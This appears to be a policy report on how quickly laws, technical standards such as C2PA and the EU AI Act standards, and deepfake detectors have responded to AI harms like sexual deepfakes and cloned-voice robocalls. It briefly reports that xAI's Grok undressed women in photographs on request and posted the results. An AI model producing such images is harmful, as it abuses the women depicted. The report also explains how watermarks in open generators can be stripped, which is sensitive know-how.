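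These totals overstate how well the states protect adults. Some of the 48 states have laws only on child sexual abuse material, and others only on images of adults. Ryan puts the number with both at 36. Cole reports that Ohio, where Strahler lived, still had no law specifically on deepfakes in September 2026. For children, the totals make states look slower than they were, because Ballotpedia leaves out laws from before 2019 and several states had banned computer-generated images of child abuse since the 1990s.

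Virginia's quick response also shows how much the speed of legislation depends on existing law. American states began to pass laws against sharing real intimate images about 12 years before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so a state with such a law could add fake images to it in a few words. At the federal level, publishing even a real intimate image of an adult without consent was not in itself a crime until 2025, so Congress was catching up with two harms at once, only one of which AI had caused.

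### Brussels and New Delhi

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the Commission proposed it, but most of its rules applied later. Its bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and the duties of general-purpose model developers from August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has since moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The EU delayed these rules partly because the European technical standards were not ready.

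The amending law also contains one of the EU's faster responses. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Commission's draft of November 2025 contained no such ban. A few weeks later, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs on request to undress women and post the results publicly. Parliament and the member states then added the ban, which will apply about eleven months after the scandal. Legislators could act quickly because a suitable bill was already open, as with the rules for general-purpose models in the original Act.

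A 2024 EU directive on violence against women also requires member states to make publishing sexual deepfakes a crime, but they have until June 2027 to pass the national laws needed to carry it out.

India took a less direct route, starting with advice and later imposing binding rules. In March 2024 its IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. It dropped this requirement two weeks later, after start-ups protested. Lawyers doubted that the advisory was legally binding. The ministry published draft rules on synthetic media in October 2025 and final ones in February 2026. The final rules require labels on AI-made content and give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after an official order. Platforms had ten days to comply with the new rules.

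| Measure | Start | End | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ruling on cloned voices in robocalls | Fake Biden calls, 21 January 2024 | Ruling takes effect, 8 February 2024 | 18 days |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate imagery | Grok scandal, around the new year 2026 | Ban applies, 2 December 2026 | about 11 months |
| India's rules on synthetic media | First advisory on AI models, 1 March 2024 | Rules take effect, 20 February 2026 | about 24 months |
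| EU AI Act | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Entry into force, 1 August 2024 | about 39 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, original date | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Duties apply, 2 August 2026 | about 63 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, postponed date | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Duties apply, 2 December 2027 | about 79 months |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products, postponed date | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Duties apply, 2 August 2028 | about 87 months |

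The rows do not form a ranking because their starting events differ. India's ministry had already warned platforms about deepfakes in November 2023, after a fake video of an actress spread widely, and counting from then adds almost four months. The EU AI Act also covers many harms, not just one. Still, a company that sells recruitment software in Europe will have had more than six and a half years between the first draft of its duties and the day they apply. If AI's time horizon on METR's tasks keeps doubling every three to four months, that period is long enough for about 20 to 26 doublings.

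### How the robocall ruling took eighteen days

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. A political consultant had ordered the recording, made with ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software. On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that calls with cloned voices need the recipient's consent. The ruling took effect the same day.

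The FCC only had to declare that a cloned voice is artificial, without writing a new prohibition, because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress had chosen a word broad enough to cover a technology that arrived three decades later. The Act's existing penalties also apply to cloned-voice calls, including recipients' right to sue for at least $500 per call.

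The agency had also opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, so it had already collected comments when the fake Biden calls made the question urgent. Its five commissioners could settle the question with a single vote, and all of them agreed. No sizable industry wanted to defend automated calls that used voices cloned without consent.

The response came eighteen days after one famous incident, but about a year after January 2023, when people were already misusing cheap cloned voices. The ruling also did little to punish the consultant responsible. The FCC fined him $6 million under a different law, which forbids falsifying the number that appears on people's phones, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025.

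A quick interpretation is also easier to undo than a statute. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. The FCC can therefore no longer guarantee that judges will treat a cloned voice as "artificial", although they may well do so, since that is the natural meaning of the word.

The same method would not have worked for sexual deepfakes. Publishing intimate images was not a federal offence, so agencies had no rule to reinterpret. An institution can respond in weeks when an older rule already covers the conduct in general terms, but otherwise legislators have to pass a new one.

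### Did the laws work?

A law passed quickly may still fail to protect anyone. It is too early to tell whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act is working, and the available figures are poor. Its criminal provisions had been in force for seven months when Grok began generating images that undressed women at users' request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. That figure is extrapolated from a sample, and many of the images may not be explicit enough to fall under the Act, but it suggests that the threat of prison had not discouraged many people.

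The duty to remove images did not yet apply, and it might not have helped much if it had. The Act punishes people who publish forgeries and requires platforms to remove them on request, but it does not ban making them or offering software that makes them. According to the National Law Review, it is an open question whether the Act covers tools that produce images rather than just host them. The EU's ban is aimed at this gap.

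Statistics on abuse are hard to interpret. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), written by a law firm that represents victims, reports that "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones, had been downloaded 483 million times by April 2026. That is a running total, so it cannot show whether downloads fell after the law. TechSpot's *Ohio man pleads guilty in first case under federal law* reports that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 1.5 million tips about AI-related child abuse material in 2025. Most of these reportedly came from Amazon, which had found old abuse images in data collected for training models, so they reflect better searching more than new abuse.

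There are a few signs that the Act has had an effect. Mr. Deepfakes, then the largest website for sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025, about a week after Congress passed the Act. The site said a service provider had cut it off. The provider may have been worried about the new law, but it gave no public explanation, and journalists were exposing the people behind the site at the same time.

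Comparing states would be a better test in principle, because they passed their laws in different years. A researcher could check whether reported abuse fell in each state after its law took effect, compared with states that had no law yet. But a law also encourages victims to report abuse, so known cases may rise while abuse falls. Offenders and websites also operate across state borders, which makes the comparison less clear.

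Enforcement is likely to remain the weak point. Experts told Michigan Public that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026). Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, so no single company could have stopped him by closing his account. He was easy to find because he telephoned his victims, but someone who makes one image with an open model on his own computer and posts it anonymously leaves much less evidence.

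### General law and the value of waiting

Many lawyers would say that this comparison rests on a mistake, because fraud, stalking, extortion and defamation are illegal whatever tool the offender uses. If so, the date of a new statute is a poor guide to when people gained protection. The judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar argument about the internet in 1996. He advised legislators to rely on sound general rules, because they err most often when technology is "galloping forward".

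The Strahler case supports him surprisingly well. Most of the 15 years came from laws that do not mention AI, and prosecutors would have had a strong case even if Congress had never passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The robocall ruling, another good example, was fast because the 1991 law was so general.

Studies that count AI laws tend to miss general laws that also apply to AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from 2020 to January 2026. It used a language model to classify how thoroughly each document dealt with 24 risks and 14 sectors, then compared the results with experts' ratings of each sector's vulnerability. Finance and health care received less attention than their ratings would suggest. But the archive behind the study typically excludes general laws, so it would leave out an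 ordinary fraud statute that applies to a bank's use of AI. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that low coverage does not prove inadequate governance. The documents also include proposals that never became law, so the study measures attention more than protection.

Haste can also produce bad laws. California's AB 2839, which banned certain deceptive election content, took effect on 17 September 2024, the day the governor signed it. A maker of satirical videos sued the same day, and 15 days later a federal judge blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He blocked it permanently in August 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, and the state appealed. The judge also stopped California from enforcing a companion law against X and the video site Rumble, because that law conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from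 liability for users' posts.

More time would probably not have saved these laws, though. Political speech has the strongest protection in American law, and a ban on misleading satire would face the same objection even after five years of drafting. Laws on intimate images have done much better. The highest courts of six states have upheld theirs, but those cases concerned the general offence of sharing intimate images without consent, and none tested a duty to remove images within 48 hours. Critics of that duty point out that a platform risks a fine if it leaves an unlawful image up, but is protected if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Platforms therefore have a strong incentive to delete images without first checking whether they are lawful.

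The TAKE IT DOWN Act also has a drafting flaw that a slower process might have caught. Its criminal part lists "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, but the part on platforms mentions only intimate visual depictions. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a court could conclude that Congress meant the two terms to be distinct, and that platforms need not remove deepfakes, even though the Act's full title includes the word "Deepfakes". The opposite reading is at least as plausible, since the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The Act also does not define "publish", so sending a forgery to one person may not count as publishing it.

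Will Rinehart, a policy analyst, makes the case for delay with real options theory, a method that companies use to time investments. When a decision is costly to reverse and its results are uncertain, being able to wait for more information is worth something. In a simplified version, suppose that a law passed today has a probability *p* of being a bad one that a later legislature would have avoided, at a cost *B*. Suppose also that the law would prevent harm *H* each year, and that the legislature would wait *T* years. Waiting is then better if

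*pB* > *HT*.

This supports waiting when legislators know little and will soon know more. For a broad law on advanced AI, *p* may well be high. The EU's 2021 draft, which did not foresee ChatGPT, is a fair example. But the argument holds only if legislators learn something useful during the delay. By 2019 they knew that people were using deepfakes to humiliate women, and that the right rule was roughly the one Virginia had just adopted. Congress does not seem to have learned anything in the next six years that made its law better.

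The theory also treats the harm as a yearly loss that society can weigh against others, but particular people bear it and cannot get those years back. In the Texas school case, a fake nude picture of one of the girls, who was 14, stayed on Snapchat for months, until Senator Cruz contacted the company himself. Victims have used copyright law to get their own photographs removed, but it may not help with a picture that someone else's software made. In January 2025, 18 states still had no law on sexual deepfakes. In those states, there might be no criminal law that applied unless the victim had also suffered threats, stalking or extortion.

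General law therefore works well against conduct that was already illegal, such as Strahler's threats or a fraudulent phone call, but it is poorly suited to someone who publishes a single fake picture of a colleague and never contacts her. Before 2019, publishing such a picture was often not a crime anywhere in the United States.

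## How long have technical standards taken?

The EU AI Act requires developers of generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on the images, video, sound and text their systems produce, but it does not define the mark. Engineers have to do that in a technical standard, a document that describes how to build or test something precisely enough for different companies to get compatible results. If a camera maker and a social network follow the same standard for provenance data, the network can read the data the camera adds to a file. Legislators could order both companies to cooperate, but few legislators could design the file format, and they would have to amend the law whenever someone found a fault in the format.

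Standards are usually voluntary, and private organisations write most of them, but some have legal weight. The European Commission requests harmonised standards and later cites them in the EU's Official Journal. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A Commission spokesman told Euronews (2025) that these standards "are not mandatory" but make compliance much easier. Without them, each company has to decide for itself how much testing is enough and defend its decision to a regulator.

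### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, starts each standard with a three-month vote on whether to develop it. Approval requires a simple majority of the participating members of the relevant committee, and at least five of them must nominate experts. A working group then writes a draft, which the committee studies as a "committee draft". Once the committee agrees, the text becomes a Draft International Standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, according to ISO (2026). There is usually a confirming vote on a final draft before publication.

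An old ISO planning sheet allows at most two years for an accelerated project and three by default. The Enterprise Engagement Alliance's *Enterprise Engagement and ISO Standards eBook* gives three years as the average. Some of the delay is deliberate. ISO's rules, in a copy hosted by Metanorma, discourage delegates from raising substantial points for the first time at a meeting, because other delegations could not consult people at home before answering. So a committee with members in dozens of countries spends much of its time waiting for replies.

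### How provenance data and watermarks work

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), evaluates three ways to tell AI-generated media from genuine recordings: signed provenance data, watermarks and fingerprints.

With signed provenance data, a camera or image generator attaches a record of how it made the file. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature against a list of trusted signers. This reveals tampering, but the record is easy to lose. A screenshot of the picture has no record, and many websites strip the data when they compress an upload. A valid signature also proves only where the file came from, so someone could photograph a fake on a good screen and get a correctly signed photograph.

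A watermark is a slight change to pixels or sound that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. It can survive a screenshot, though heavy editing may destroy it. With fingerprinting, the generator's owner stores a compact description of each output in a database, without changing the file, and later checks suspicious files against it.

### C2PA was ready before the image generators

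Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021. They published version 1.0 of their specification for signed provenance data eleven months later, in January 2022. It was therefore drafted and published seven months before the first big step in synthetic images, Stability AI's release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022.

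Companies took much longer to use the specification, whose user-facing name is Content Credentials.

| Date | Event | Months since C2PA's founding |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Version 1.0 of the specification | 11 |
| March 2023 | Adobe's image generator Firefly attaches credentials | 25 |
| October 2023 | Leica sells the first camera with credentials built in | 32 |
| February 2024 | OpenAI adds credentials to images from DALL-E 3 | 36 |
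| May 2024 | TikTok starts to label uploads that carry credentials | 39 |
| August 2025 | Google's Pixel 10 phones sign photographs by default | 54 |

These are first adoptions, so they make the spread of the standard look faster than it was. C2PA counts more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates, but a company can join without marking any files. Early products also had faults. In 2025 Nikon added credentials to one of its cameras and withdrew all the certificates within weeks, after a photographer got the camera to sign an image it had not taken.

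Viewers benefit only if the platform keeps the data and shows it to them, and in late 2025 most platforms did not. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its credentials, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice in the description, where few people would look.

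Both tests are about a year old, so the rates may have changed, and the Post used only one video. According to C2PA, TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026. But the tests took place almost four years after version 1.0 of the standard, so the time spent drafting it is unlikely to explain the missing labels. Platforms had little reason to hurry, since labels cost money and may put people off popular videos. From January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to show users the provenance data that comes with a file and forbid them from knowingly removing it.

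### A detour through ISO

C2PA also wanted its specification to become an ISO standard, which governments and public buyers can refer to more comfortably than an industry group's document. The project began on 28 October 2024, according to DIN's *Authenticity of Information*, a listing by the German national standards body. By January 2025 the specification was a Draft International Standard, and ISO's *Authenticity of Information* showed it open to comments and votes from national bodies. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* explains that the draft was on a fast track that leads straight to publication after a positive vote. ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, voted no and sent comments.

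In July 2025, DIN listed the project as a committee draft, an earlier stage, and still listed it that way a year later. The listings don't include a reason, but the most likely explanation is that the draft met too many objections and the committee took it back. The fast track has therefore taken at least 20 months without producing a standard.

Meanwhile, C2PA has kept revising its own text and launched version 2.3 in February 2026, so an ISO edition approved in 2025 would already be out of date. Similarly, ISO published the first part of JPEG Trust, a related standard for image provenance, on 27 January 2025 and had marked it for revision by 19 April, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2025). The delay at ISO has probably done little harm so far, because camera makers and AI companies adopted C2PA's own version without waiting for ISO.

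### Why open generators can leave the marks out

A company that runs a closed image generator can mark every image before the user receives it, but users of an open generator can change the software to skip that step. The original Stable Diffusion code added an invisible watermark after generating the image, and anyone could delete the line that did so. Signed provenance data is no harder to avoid. A developer cannot put its secret key in public code without revealing it, and someone making a fake has no reason to sign it with their own key.

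Developers can try to build the watermark into the weights. Researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria did this in 2023 with a method called Stable Signature, which trains the last part of an image generator to leave a watermark in every image it produces. In *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), Hu and colleagues removed the watermark by fine-tuning that part of the model, with little loss of image quality.

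Built-in marks are still worth having, because many people who misuse a generator will not bother to remove them. But they do not help with models already public, such as Stable Diffusion. A missing mark therefore cannot show that an image is genuine, and platforms have to fall back on classifiers, which estimate from the content itself whether an image is AI-generated.

Open weights do much less damage to the opposite use of provenance, proving that a genuine recording is genuine. A news agency that signs its photographs can show that they came from its cameras however good the generators become, so a standard used this way does not have to keep up with new models. But enough people have to sign their pictures, because nobody can treat an unsigned photograph as suspicious while most honest ones are unsigned.

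### The European standards for the AI Act

The Commission formally requested standards in May 2023, ten months before Parliament approved the AI Act. It had been discussing them with the standards bodies since April 2021, according to the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations that work together, and covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The deadline was 30 April 2025.

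Two weeks before that date, the schedule had already slipped to August 2025, and CEN-CENELEC told Euronews that the work would extend into 2026. That October, the target moved to the last quarter of 2026.

In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, chair of the industry group AIQI Consortium, describes how hundreds of experts argued over working methods and rules of participation. A more basic reason for the delay, according to Smith, is that the Commission had requested standards in areas with no established state of the art. Committees normally write down what good engineers already do. Here, even a better-run committee would have struggled to agree on, say, what counts as sufficient human oversight of a recruitment program, because there was not yet much practice to draw on.

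CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measures that the two organisations adopted in October 2025 as exceptional. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry, when national bodies comment and vote, went well, the organisations would skip the second vote and deal with any comments in the next version. Lawyers at CMS reported that several committee members feared the measures would undermine consensus. Their concern is understandable, because a real mistake found by a reviewer could still be published and remain until the next version.

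The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, the procedures by which a company documents, checks and maintains its AI systems. It entered the enquiry on 30 October 2025, seven weeks late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. It received formal approval on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication. The Commission then had to check it against the Act, and cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was about 41 months after the request and 17 months after the original deadline.

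The other standards are further behind. The cybersecurity standard, for instance, was still a draft in July 2026, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. If a draft that entered the enquiry in July 2026 took as long, the Commission would cite it in June 2027. Companies would then have less than six months to apply it before the rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027. This is a rough projection from one case, and later standards could move faster or be delayed. The Commission has been preparing fallback guidelines, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, so it seems to consider a further delay possible.

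The late standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, so people whose job applications go through AI software will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

### A code of practice in seven months

The EU used a quicker process, a code of practice, for marking AI-generated content. Work on the code began in November 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final text on 10 June 2026. The whole code took about as long as EN 18286 took to get from the start of its enquiry to approval.

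| Document | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code on marking AI content | Work begins, November 2025 | Final text, June 2026 | about 7 months |
| C2PA specification 1.0 | Coalition founded, February 2021 | Publication, January 2022 | 11 months |
| C2PA as an ISO standard | Project begins, October 2024 | Still a committee draft, July 2026 | at least 20 months |
| EN 18286 | Commission's request, May 2023 | Approval, June 2026 | about 37 months |
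| EN 18286 | Commission's request, May 2023 | Cited in Official Journal, October 2026 | about 41 months |

The comparison somewhat favors the code. Independent experts wrote it with comments from hundreds of interested parties, but no national bodies had to vote on it. The experts could also build on existing techniques, including C2PA's, and did not have to specify every technical detail. Still, the code gives companies much of what they need from a standard. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use it to demonstrate compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*.

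Even so, developers had less than eight weeks between the final text and 2 August 2026, when the duty to mark content began to apply. Systems already on the market have until 2 December. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* in The Brussels Times. As with C2PA's membership, the number of signatories does not measure how much content is marked or how many viewers see the marks.

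### What consensus is worth

The slow procedure has advantages. CEN's members in 34 countries must adopt a European standard and withdraw national ones that conflict with it, so a company can follow one document instead of many. People who would otherwise have no say can influence the text. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standard-setting, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clearer requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Reviewers can also stop a weak draft, as they may have done with C2PA's at ISO.

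The value of this depends on who takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence in Brussels, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of the AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. This is not surprising, since taking part means paying for years of meetings, which most charities cannot do. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies become more transparent.

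Broad agreement matters most when a standard carries legal weight, as EN 18286 does, because a private committee then in effect decides what the law requires. It matters less for a file format like C2PA's, because the coalition can fix a flaw by publishing a new version within a year, and the flaw would not take away job applicants' rights in the meantime.

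## How long do detection tools take, and how long do they keep working?

A detection tool can appear within months of a new generator, but it may not stay accurate for long. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports that RINE, a publicly available detector, recognises about 75% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 in a collection of posts on X, but only 39% of those from late 2025.

Detectors may need updates whenever generators change enough, but laws do not. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, also covers forgeries made with later generators.

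### How a detector works

To build a detector, researchers collect genuine files and synthetic ones from known generators, then train a model to tell them apart. The model finds statistical differences by itself, such as faint regular patterns in the pixels. It gives each new file a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a file counts as synthetic. A lower threshold catches more fakes but flags more genuine files.

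Researchers often report a detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For audio, they usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

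The differences a detector learns may be specific to the generators in its training data. Audio detectors often memorise such cues, and *TwinShift* (2025) describes how their performance collapses when a new synthesis method doesn't produce those cues.

The new fakes may still be detectable, though. Many speech generators work in two stages, one that plans the sound and one that turns the plan into a waveform. A detector that relies on traces from one stage can fail when a developer improves that stage, even if the speech still differs from a real voice in other ways. *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026) warns that a rise in a detector's error rate after a generator is updated does not necessarily mean that the speech has become indistinguishable from real speech. Retraining the detector can help as long as some detectable difference remains.

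### OpenAI's text classifier

OpenAI launched a free tool for detecting AI-written text on 31 January 2023, two months after releasing ChatGPT. The tool was a language model fine-tuned on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a human and the other by one of several developers' models. On a set of difficult English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and that its result should not be the main basis for a decision.

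On 20 July, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI withdrew the tool because of its low accuracy. GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, but the rates published at launch were already poor. The episode is therefore better evidence that OpenAI released a weak tool quickly than that better models made a good one obsolete. It is also weak evidence about the text detectors that companies such as GPTZero and Pangram sell today.

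### Deepfakes in circulation

Many detectors do much better in the laboratory than on files that people share. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024. Users of social media or of TrueMedia.org, a free detection site, had suspected that each file was fake. The files came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. A team of seven labelled them by looking for the original sources, reading professional fact-checks and searching for signs of manipulation.

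The researchers then tested three open-source detectors for each medium, first as published and then after further training on 60% of the new collection. They also tested 22 commercial detectors. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the three open-source detectors, and the last two show the best result.

| Medium | AUC on the detectors' original tests | AUC on the 2024 files | Best AUC after further training | Best commercial AUC |
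|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The published detectors were thus only slightly better than guessing. (The averages are calculated from the individual results. For video they give a fall of 41%, although the paper states 50%.)

New generators explain only part of the fall. People mostly sent TrueMedia.org files that they could not judge themselves, so the collection is harder to classify than a random sample of online files. Some of the files also differed from the training data in ways unrelated to the generator. Audio detectors, for example, were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, even after further training.

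One comparison comes closer to isolating the generator's effect. Two video detectors were about 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, the kind of generator behind OpenAI's Sora, than on other clips. After further training that included such clips, the gap shrank to about 5%.

No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues regard as a lower bound for trained human analysts. They based that bound on how often their own labellers agreed with each other, not on a test of analysts' accuracy. The commercial detectors' audio score is probably too high, because the team labelled a recording it could not trace as fake only if at least two commercial detectors had also done so.

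### Images from later generators

A cleaner way to measure ageing is to train a detector on older generators and test it on later ones. In *AI-GenBench*, Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) sorted 36 image generators from 2017 to August 2024 by release date into groups of four. They train a detector on the first group and test it on the second, then train it on both and test it on the third, and so on.

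Detectors' performance dropped most when they were first tested on Stable Diffusion. It dropped less sharply one or two rounds earlier, when Stable Diffusion's technical forerunners appeared. Detectors did better on generators that resembled ones they had already seen. How long a detector keeps working seems to depend less on its age than on when someone releases a generator that works in a new way.

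The detector with the highest AUC in these first tests averaged an AUC of 0.94 on the next group, but classified only 84% of the images correctly. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks files, while accuracy also depends on the threshold for flagging them, and a threshold that suits familiar generators may be wrong for new ones. The accuracy figure is closer to what a newsroom or platform would experience.

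Some of the same researchers later raised the average AUC to 0.97, mainly by training for longer and by compressing the training images repeatedly, as social networks do (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025, *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*). This is good evidence against the idea that every new generator defeats every detector, although the newest generator in the test was more than a year old.

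Detectors lose much more accuracy when they go without updates for longer. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) trained eleven detectors only on images from ProGAN, a generator from 2017. Their average accuracies ranged from 79% to 96% on images from ProGAN and other older generators, but only from 51% to 81% on images from 19 diffusion models released from 2020 to 2024.

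The figures for X at the start of this section come from *The Synthetic Media Shift*, which tested detection on 10,866 images that X's volunteer fact-checkers had described as AI-generated and an equal number of real images posted with misleading captions. RINE's false-alarm rate changed much less than its hit rate, so an ageing detector mostly lets more fakes through. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) identifies the same main risk when AI-art detectors are used on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

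A positive result also becomes weaker evidence as the detector ages. Assuming equal numbers of real and fake images in each half-year, RINE's hit rate and accuracy imply that it was about 2.8 times as likely to flag a fake as a real image in early 2023, but only about 1.3 times as likely in late 2025. General-purpose AI models that can look at images also became less effective over time, but some did better. Google's Gemma 3 caught 82% of the fakes from early 2023 and 62% of those from late 2025.

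The newest detectors appear to lose effectiveness more slowly. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) presents a detector called FOX and tests it on 14 generators released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. FOX had an AUC of 0.93 on these, compared with 0.96 on the full set of 33 generators. Four other methods, trained on the same data, scored between 0.83 and 0.89.

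Much simpler detectors can also do well if researchers build them on a recent vision model already trained on a huge number of images. In *Simplicity Prevails* (2026), three such detectors averaged 89% to 94% accuracy on a set of more recent generators. The paper raises the question of whether these vision models have learned general signs of AI generation or only memorised patterns from their training data. If they have only memorised patterns, the advantage may disappear with generators released after the vision model.

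These results are hard to reconcile with the ones from X, but the difference likely arises because the detectors in the X test used their original training and images on X have often been compressed, cropped and edited. As *AIGI-26* (2026) points out, a good score also reflects the generator versions that were available when researchers built the test.

### Speech and video

Fake speech detectors are much less accurate against newer speech generators. In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025), the best detector had an equal error rate of 0.82% on a standard test. Against two newer generators, MaskGCT and FireRedTTS-1S, the lowest error rates for any detector were 25% and 31%. Several detectors had error rates above 60%, which is worse than guessing.

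Detectors also differ in which generators they fail on. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) tested four types of detector against three modern speech generators and found none that was robust against all three. A proprietary detector from UncovAI separated real speech from fake almost perfectly, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it had already been trained on those generators, which would have made its task much easier.

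Independent results are even worse for video. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on fake footage from nine sources. Their average AUC was 0.51 to 0.57 for open-source generators and 0.44 to 0.54 for closed ones. When set to flag 5% of genuine videos, the detectors caught on average only 3% to 8% of the fakes, about as many as random flagging would catch.

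Other tests had more mixed results. A detector in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) was 86% accurate on one unfamiliar generator, but needed significant improvement on Sora, Veo and Jimeng. *EA-Swin* (2026) reports 97% accuracy for its own detector on generators not in its training data.

That last result is impressive, but the detector had trained on videos from Veo 3 and Sora 2, so it does not show how well the detector would have caught their videos when those models were released. Its developers also chose the test. The older detectors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* had excellent scores on their original tests too, so it would be sensible to wait for an independent test.

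### How quickly can makers catch up?

No one seems to have systematically measured the time between a new generator's release and a detector that works on it. *EA-Swin*, a paper describing one such detector, appeared in February 2026, about nine months after Veo 3 and five months after Sora 2. These intervals probably overstate the delay, since the detector must have worked before the paper came out, and companies can update commercial detectors without announcing it.

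*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) claims that new speech architectures emerge monthly while retraining takes months or years, but it does not appear to measure either. The training itself can be quick. In *AI-GenBench*, the slowest detector took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card for all nine rounds.

Most of the delay therefore probably comes from collecting examples, testing the new version and getting it to users. If a generator's weights are open, detector makers can produce as many examples as they like on their own computers as soon as it is released. With a closed generator, they depend on the developer's service or on fakes that other people have posted.

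Detectors may not need many examples to adapt to a new generator. The continual-learning framework mentioned above updates a detector whenever its accuracy on a new generator falls below 90%, using about 100 to 1,000 new images each time. It needed updates for 13 of its 27 generators, which were released over almost seven years, so it averaged about one update every six months.

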